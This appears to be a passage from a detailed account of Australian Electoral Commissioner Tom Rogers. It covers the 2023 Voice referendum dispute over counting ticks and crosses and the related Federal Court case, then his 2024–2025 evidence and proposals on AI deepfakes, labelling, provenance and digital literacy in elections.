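On 24 August Dutton, who was campaigning for No, and Michaelia Cash, the shadow attorney-general, wrote to Rogers. Dutton and Cash (2023) called the approach "fundamentally lopsided". They accepted that it broadly matched earlier practice but argued that this did not make it appropriate or legally correct. They also asked the AEC to publish the legal advice, since it had relied on that advice in public for years.

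Critics could argue that the rule was unfair without claiming that anyone at the AEC was biased. If 10,000 Yes supporters ignored the instructions and used ticks, and 10,000 No supporters ignored them and used crosses, the AEC would count the ticks and reject the crosses. Yes would gain 10,000 votes, whereas under an even-handed rule the two groups would cancel each other out. The Act's own examples, "Y" and "N", treat the two sides alike, and Dutton and Cash objected that the AEC had gone well beyond them.

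Dutton overstated the rule's practical effect when he told 2GB that it gave Yes a "very, very strong advantage" (quoted in Osborne, 2023, *Ticked-off Dutton seeks referendum vote method clarity*). At the 1999 referendum, under one per cent of ballot papers were informal on either question, and many of those were informal for reasons other than crosses.

The AEC made this point in its reply of 25 August, *Referendum voting instructions* (2023). It said that it could not ignore the savings provisions and that many people use a cross to mark approval on forms. It "completely and utterly" rejected the suggestion that it was undermining the fairness of the vote. It summarised the legal advice but did not respond to the request to publish it.

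Dutton's own paperwork supported the AEC's view that a cross can be ambiguous. The New Daily's *Electoral watchdog rebukes Peter Dutton as it clarifies referendum legal advice* reported that he had used an "x" for "yes", "no" and "not applicable" answers on his candidate form for the 2022 election. The comparison is imperfect because the form had separate boxes for those answers, while the referendum ballot had only one.

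Parliament could have settled the matter by declaring that a cross means No, as the Act already did for the letter "N". It amended the Act in March 2023 but did not make this change. Dutton said he was open to a further change, but a government source told Osborne that the government would not respond to "fantasy and fiction".

Others went much further than the letter, and some took the way officials read a cross as evidence of a conspiracy to decide the result. Warren Mundine, a leader of the No campaign, questioned the AEC's integrity, and the campaign released a video with a song that included the words "The fight was fixed". Crikey reported that Dutton had called the process "rigged", but quoted only that word, which does not appear in his letter. Posts by the former MP Craig Kelly and the neo-Nazi Blair Cottrell that called the vote manipulated or fixed reached hundreds of thousands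 of people.

### Babet v Electoral Commissioner

Ralph Babet, a senator from Victoria, and the businessman Clive Palmer took Rogers to the Federal Court. They asked the court to order the AEC to count crosses as No votes or, failing that, to stop counting ticks as Yes votes.

Justice Rares heard *Babet v Electoral Commissioner* on 20 September 2023 and dismissed it the same day. He applied a High Court test from 1962, under which a voter's intention must be unmistakable from the ballot paper itself and officials may not make even a shrewd guess. A cross failed this test because the voter might be rejecting the proposal, selecting "yes" out of habit from other forms, or refusing to answer. A tick beside "Do you approve this proposed alteration?" could only mean approval.

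Babet and Palmer appealed and reversed their priorities. They now mainly wanted the court to exclude ticks, and asked it to count crosses only if that failed. They argued that, because voting is compulsory, someone might tick the box to satisfy the law without meaning to answer the question. They also argued that a tick might mean different things to people from different cultures or generations. The three appeal judges rejected both arguments on 9 October and published their reasons on 12 October, two days before polling day. They saw no reason to think that voters would understand a tick less well than the word "yes".

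Babet and Palmer had a better argument about crosses. They said that a cross shows approval on other forms because the person is choosing one box from several, but that with a single box and only two possible answers, it had to mean No. In *Babet v Electoral Commissioner* (2023), the Federal Court of Australia replied that people commonly put a cross in a box to show approval, and noted that election laws in New South Wales and South Australia accept a cross as a vote for a candidate. Those ballots offer several boxes, so the examples don't fully answer the objection. But Babet and Palmer had to show that a cross unmistakably meant No, so the judges only had to find a real doubt about its meaning on this ballot.

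The judges also considered whether the rule made Rogers appear partisan. They held that he was applying a legal test to marks on ballot papers, not choosing between policies. Even if he had been wrong about the law, they found, his view was so clearly arguable that the error alone would not have called his neutrality into question. Babet and Palmer's barrister told the judges that he was not alleging actual bias.

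### The result

No won by 60.06 per cent to 39.94 per cent and carried all six states. Only the Australian Capital Territory voted Yes. Rogers announced the outcome on 27 October, once the outstanding votes could no longer change it, and returned the writ on 6 November.

Turnout was 89.95 per cent of people on the roll, well below the 95.1 per cent at the 1999 referendum. Part of the difference arose because a larger share of eligible people were enrolled in 2023. As a share of everyone eligible, turnout was about 88 per cent in 2023 and roughly 90 per cent in 1999, although the AEC estimated eligibility differently in 1999.

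Voters cast 155,545 informal papers, or 0.98 per cent of the total. The table below uses official figures from the Australian Electoral Commission's *2023 Referendum* (2023) to show what the result would have been if all of them had been votes for the losing side.

| | Yes share | No's lead | Informal papers | Yes share with all informal papers added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 41.0% | 899,116 | 57,285 | 41.7% |
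| Victoria | 45.9% | 334,228 | 39,038 | 46.4% |
| Queensland | 31.8% | 1,157,541 | 27,266 | 32.4% |
| South Australia | 35.8% | 330,573 | 11,478 | 36.5% |
| Western Australia | 36.7% | 420,663 | 13,454 | 37.3% |
| Tasmania | 41.1% | 66,254 | 3,967 | 41.7% |
| National | 39.9% | 3,165,898 | 155,545 | 40.5% |

Yes would have lost nationally and in every state even if every informal paper had been counted as a Yes vote. No's national lead was about 20 times the number of informal papers, and its lead in Victoria, the closest state, was more than eight times the number there. Counting crosses as No votes would not have changed the result either, because No won without them.

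The rule could have unfairly favoured one side without deciding the result. After the count, AEC staff sorted the informal papers and found 8,140 crosses, about one for every 2,000 votes. Even if all of these voters meant No, rejecting their papers could have changed the national majority only if Yes had led by 8,140 votes or fewer. The AEC's study covered only informal papers, so it did not show how many ticks officials had counted for Yes. The weeks of publicity about the dispute may also have reduced the number of crosses by persuading some people not to use one.

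Dutton and Cash were right that the rule could affect the two sides unequally. But the Act required Rogers to count every clear vote and reject every unclear one, and did not allow him to discard clear Yes votes for the sake of balance. Only parliament could have changed the law to treat ticks and crosses the same way.

Parliament's Joint Standing Committee on Electoral Matters tabled the final report *Conduct of the 2022 federal election and other matters* (2023) on 27 November 2023, three weeks after Rogers returned the referendum writ. The report came mainly from an inquiry into the 2022 election and was published more than two months before the AEC's own report on the referendum.

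In that report the AEC praised its own "high integrity and professionalism". It also reported that officials rejected only 2 per cent of postal votes after it redesigned the forms, compared with 7.1 per cent in 2022. At the earlier rate, roughly 90,000 more people would have lost their vote, over ten times the number who marked a cross. The AEC called its practice of hiring and training temporary staff in the last weeks before a vote outdated, and warned that mistakes by hurried, briefly trained workers could affect people's ability to vote. The workers' union had made a similar complaint after the 2016 election.

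## Evidence on AI, retirement and succession, 2024–2026

In March 2024 the Senate set up a committee to examine how Australia was adopting artificial intelligence. Its interim report dealt only with elections and democracy, and Rogers was one of the main witnesses on those subjects. The AEC lodged a two-page submission on 10 May, and Rogers gave evidence on 20 May, seven months before his term ended.

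### What Rogers told the senators

The Australian Electoral Commission's *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) gave examples of AI in politics from five countries. Before the New Hampshire presidential primary in January, a robocall imitating Joe Biden's voice urged people not to vote. In Pakistan, the jailed former prime minister Imran Khan claimed victory in an AI-made video. In Indonesia, an AI recreation of the late president Suharto endorsed his old party. In India, a recreation of M. Karunanidhi, a late chief minister of Tamil Nadu, praised the son who now held that office. South Korea banned deepfake campaign videos for 90 days before its April election, and its electoral commission reportedly found 388 violations.

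The New Hampshire call was the only individual case that was clearly about the act of voting. Most of the others were attempts to persuade people, and the AEC would have had little power over similar material in Australia. The submission offered no evidence that any of the cases had changed an election result.

In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024), Rogers said the AEC had neither the legal tools nor the technical means to deter, detect or adequately deal with false AI content about the election process. This overstated the legal gap, because section 329 already covers lies about where or how to vote during an election period, though it may not cover another of his examples, false claims that voting is insecure. The technical gap was wider. No law required anyone to label AI-made electoral material, so the AEC would depend on others to identify it.

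He listed several options that other countries were trying:

- a national digital literacy campaign
- new legislation
- voluntary and mandatory codes for technology companies
- compulsory watermarking of AI-generated electoral content
- voluntary codes of conduct for candidates and parties.

Rogers did not want a blanket ban on AI in campaigns, Dudley-Nicholson reported in *Voters should be warned about AI-generated election ads*. He said a ban would be very hard to enforce and that some uses, such as translating campaign messages, could be helpful. He also complained that social media companies were less willing to remove disinformation than in 2022.

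Rogers did have some praise for Meta. He and his colleagues had tried to make its new AI search tool give false information about Australian elections, and had failed. He called the test unscientific, and the AEC was doing further checks.

### A fake call and a fake leader

Rogers separated falsehoods about how to vote from falsehoods about politics, and the law treats the two differently. Suppose that in the last week of a campaign thousands of people get a call, supposedly from the AEC, saying that polling day has moved from Saturday to Sunday. The call is likely to mislead them about casting a vote, so whoever is behind it has probably committed an offence under section 329, whether a person or a machine produced the voice. The AEC can go to court or to the police, and it can announce the right date without taking sides. The practical difficulties are that phone calls leave no public copy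 for staff to find, the caller may be overseas, and an injunction on the Monday after polling day is too late.

A party could pay for a video that uses AI to imitate the rival leader's face and voice, showing the leader making a promise they never made to abolish the age pension. Including the required authorisation would satisfy section 321D, and section 329 would not apply because viewers would still know when, where and how to vote. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* (Pocock, 2024) quotes Rogers confirming that such an advertisement would be lawful "so long as it was appropriately authorised". The leader could sue or seek an injunction, but the AEC could not intervene.

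If the fake leader also told supporters to vote by text message, section 329 would apply to that part of the video. A private person who posted the pension video unpaid, and not on behalf of a party, would probably not need an authorisation.

Rogers did not ask for power over the pension video. He saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to enforce laws about political truth, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Impacts of AI on Democracy*. The AEC, which declares the winner, would have to rule during the campaign that one side's advertisement was false, giving that side's supporters a reason to distrust the count. Distrust had arisen quickly during the Voice referendum, when a long-standing rule about crosses led to accusations of rigging.

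In iTnews' *AEC checks Meta AI's handling of election questions*, Rogers said complaints about political truth should go "somewhere else - may I say, anywhere else". He expected the AEC to receive them anyway, and said it would refer many to others, possibly including the federal police.

South Australia is an obvious test of Rogers's argument because it has long banned misleading political advertising and has its electoral commissioner handle complaints. Evidence that this had reduced public trust in the commissioner's office would have made his case much stronger. Without such evidence, the danger to public trust is plausible but unproven.

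### The committee splits

The committee, chaired by Labor's Tony Sheldon, reported in October 2024. It accepted Rogers's point about neutrality and saw little merit in giving the AEC a much larger role. It thought AI disinformation was almost certain at the next election, but doubted there was time to design and pass a good law before then. The AEC had warned of this in May.

Dudley-Nicholson writes in *AI deepfake ads set to screen during federal election* that four of the six members disagreed with the report. David Shoebridge of the Greens wanted a temporary ban on political deepfakes in time for the election, and the independent David Pocock wanted to rule out generative AI altogether. The two Coalition senators thought the report went too far. McGrath and Reynolds responded to each recommendation in *Dissenting report*.

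| Committee's recommendation | Coalition senators' response |
|---|---|
| Voluntary codes on watermarking and credentials for AI content before the 2025 election | No objection in principle, but wait for lessons from the US election |
| A review of rules for political deepfakes, including bans during election periods, with a legislative response before the following election | Welcome a review, but oppose a rushed law |
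| Make any new restrictions fit with planned rules on high-risk AI, misinformation and truth in political advertising | Strongly opposed |
| Apply the rules for high-risk AI to systems used in elections and politics | No objection in principle, but wait for lessons from the US election |
| Improve AI literacy, including among parliamentarians and officials | No objection, provided the government consults the opposition on election-related programmes |

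McGrath and Reynolds argued that telling truth from falsehood is inherently subjective and that no government body, however independent, should do it. Rogers objected only to the AEC being the judge and left room for somebody else to do it.

The Coalition argument is strongest for claims about policy, such as whether a tax plan will "destroy" an industry. It is weaker for deepfakes, because whether a leader spoke the words in a video is a question of fact. Satire is a harder problem, and the committee admitted that it did not yet know how a ban would protect parody.

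### Pope takes over

Rogers's second term ended on 14 December 2024. He had been commissioner for ten years, or nearly 11 counting his time as acting commissioner, as ministers apparently do. His deputy, Jeff Pope, became acting commissioner and ran the federal election of 3 May 2025. The government then appointed Pope for five years from December 2025.

Pope ran a national election without knowing whether the government would give him the job permanently. Rogers had been in the same position at the 2014 Senate rerun. Nothing suggests that this influenced either man, but an acting commissioner lacks the fixed term that is meant to protect a commissioner from that kind of pressure.

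### AI at the 2025 election

The campaign had fewer deepfakes than some researchers had expected. RMIT Information Integrity Hub's *The Repost #1* (2025), a newsletter published two days before the vote, collected several examples. One was an audio clip of the American podcaster Joe Rogan supposedly disparaging the foreign minister, Penny Wong. Two videos showed the Coalition frontbencher Jacinta Nampijinpa Price kissing Dutton and the former radio host Alan Jones. In another, Dutton appeared to promise in Mandarin to abolish the Aboriginal flag. Researchers also found deepfakes on Chinese-language social media that the platforms had not flagged.

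Volunteers in a University of Melbourne project reviewed posts suspected of being misinformation and flagged only five per cent as altered media, a category that includes deepfakes. The count could easily have missed private messages and phone calls, because volunteers see only what reaches them. Many of the known images were obvious jokes or insults, such as one of Albanese steering an asylum seeker boat. None of the RMIT examples contained false instructions about how to vote.

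The Nightly's *AI disinformation* reported that Labor's review of its own victory found opponents had used unlabelled AI videos and images, though Labor is not a neutral source on its opponents' conduct. Researchers who tracked social media advertising found scams and impersonation, according to ADM+S's *2025 Australian Election Advertising on Social Media*. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AI & elections* says the AEC reviewed what the major chatbots told people about federal elections and asked companies to direct users to its website.

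American evidence supports the same conclusion. *Political deepfakes and the new laws in NSW* (Roth and Gotsis, 2026) describes an analysis of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 presidential election. About 78 per cent relied on humour, emotion or cultural references rather than deception. Labels on those deepfakes would have told viewers little they didn't already know. The sample was small and came from a database that probably misses many cases.

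### No federal law yet

The government introduced the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2024* on 18 November 2024, a month before Rogers left. The bill would have prohibited materially misleading election content, including deepfakes, and required AI-made electoral material to be labelled as such. Roth and Gotsis put the maximum penalty for a deepfake at $330,000. Parliament never debated the bill, which lapsed when the election was called in March 2025.

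A similar bill, the *Electoral Legislation Amendment (Electoral Communications) Bill 2025 (No. 2)* (Parliament of Australia, 2025), reached the Senate that July. In November Pocock proposed a broader scheme that would let the eSafety Commissioner, the federal online safety regulator, order platforms to remove deepfakes of people who had not consented. Parliament had not debated it by late April 2026.

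In June 2026 the independent MP Zali Steggall was still trying to change the law. The Nightly's *MP Zali Stegall makes bid against political deepfakes and campaign disinformation* reported that the government had abandoned its own bill, citing the AEC's concern about its reputation for impartiality. Rogers had made the same argument to the Senate committee. Steggall's new bill would create an independent standards board for political advertising, according to The Point's *Without these laws our democracy is broken*. Such a board could meet Rogers's objection, provided that the AEC did not have to enforce its rulings.

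South Australia banned deepfakes in electoral advertisements in 2024, and New South Wales passed a ban covering election periods in March 2026. Publishing the pension video without the leader's written consent is now an offence during a New South Wales state campaign, punishable by up to six months in prison, but it remains lawful in a federal campaign. The New South Wales opposition argued that the state's ban breaches the constitutional freedom of political communication.

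### Second thoughts about labels

Rogers became an Officer of the Order of Australia (AO) in 2025. He is a distinguished advisor at the ANU National Security College and sits on the advisory boards of International IDEA and the Electoral Psychological Observatory at the London School of Economics. He also continued to speak about AI, and *Why Electoral Authorities Need an AI Framework* (Fernández Gibaja, 2025) quotes him as telling fellow electoral officials, "Now, we're being forced to become experts on AI".

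Rogers's views on labels changed after he left office. In 2024 Dudley-Nicholson reported that he wanted all AI-generated election material to carry a clear warning. That wording was the reporter's. In his prepared statement, Rogers referred to compulsory watermarking, which can mean either a visible mark or a hidden signal that software reads. In October 2025 he told The National Security Podcast that there was so much AI content that labels would become "like wallpaper". He suspected that legislators liked labels because they gave "the illusion of progress".

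Rogers is more measured in *AI, digital literacy and the future of democracy*, a November 2025 policy paper. He writes that labels help "at the margins" and work best alongside provenance data. He also points out that "made with AI" can mean anything from a minor edit to a complete fabrication.

The paper's main evidence against labels is *The Implied Truth Effect*, a 2020 experiment by Gordon Pennycook and colleagues. They showed people true and false news headlines, with warnings on some of the false ones. The warnings modestly reduced belief in the headlines that carried them, but people rated the unmarked false headlines as more accurate than did a comparison group who saw no warnings.

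This finding supports Rogers's worry about selective labelling. If honest campaigns label their AI material and dishonest ones don't, voters may trust the dishonest material more. But Pennycook tested warnings that fact-checkers disputed a story, whereas AI labels describe only how material was made, so the effect may not carry over. The effect also disappeared when the researchers marked some true headlines as verified, which supports better labelling as much as it counts against labels.

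Rogers also told the podcast that the catastrophic effects people had predicted from AI had not yet appeared, though electoral commissions abroad had seen "bits of it". His assessment fits the 2025 campaign and doesn't contradict his 2024 evidence, in which he told senators to expect deceptive AI content but didn't forecast a disaster. He still thought AI was spreading false information in greater volume, faster and more convincingly than before.

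### Provenance, prebunking and a national council

The policy paper recommends provenance data over labels, specifically C2PA, an open standard that attaches a signed record of a file's origin and edits. A news organisation could use this to prove that its footage of a leader was genuine. It would not help with the fake call, because ordinary phone calls carry no such record. A missing record would not prove that a video was fake either, because people can remove the data and many genuine files never had any.

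Rogers also wants bans on false polling dates, impersonation of electoral officials and AI calls meant to stop people voting. He concedes in his paper that many of these practices are already unlawful, so the gain would come mostly from better detection and stiffer penalties.

His most consistent proposal is public education. He raised the idea of a national digital literacy campaign in 2024 and again in Politics with Michelle Grattan's *Tom Rogers calls for national digital literacy campaign and more civics teaching* (2025), two months after leaving office. He favours education partly because he doubts governments can make social media companies change their algorithms, and partly because it doesn't require an official to decide what is true.

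Rogers was more confident about this than the evidence warrants. He told the Senate committee that "Stop and Consider" cost only two cents per elector, that about 20 per cent of the community recognised it, and that many of those people said it had changed how they viewed online information. But people who remember an advertisement and say it helped them may not be any better at spotting a false claim.

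For prebunking, his paper relies on a better study, which Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues published in 2022. They made short videos about tactics such as scapegoating and false choices, and tested them in six randomised experiments with about 6,500 people. They then ran videos as advertisements on YouTube, where viewers were about five percentage points better than a control group at identifying the tactic in a test question.

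Rogers calls the gains modest, cheap and durable. The study supports the first two, but the YouTube test took place within a day of viewing, so it cannot show that the benefit lasts. Recognising a tactic is also different from rejecting a false claim. A caller who gives the wrong polling day uses neither scapegoating nor a false choice, so a voter needs the correct date more than training in recognising tactics. The pension video might not use any of these tactics either.

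He told the podcast that research "consistently shows" that lies spread about six times faster than the truth. The paper cites one study for this, an analysis of Twitter from 2006 to 2017 that covered only stories fact-checkers had examined. That study provides little evidence about today's platforms or AI.

To coordinate this work, Rogers proposed a National Digital Resilience Council of security, education, communications and electoral agencies, with academics and community groups. The Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce brings some of these agencies together around elections, but it does not run school programmes or public education between elections. He suggested starting with a small, temporary forum of existing staff, and paying for digital literacy with a fraction of what governments spend on advertising. The paper gives no figure for either.
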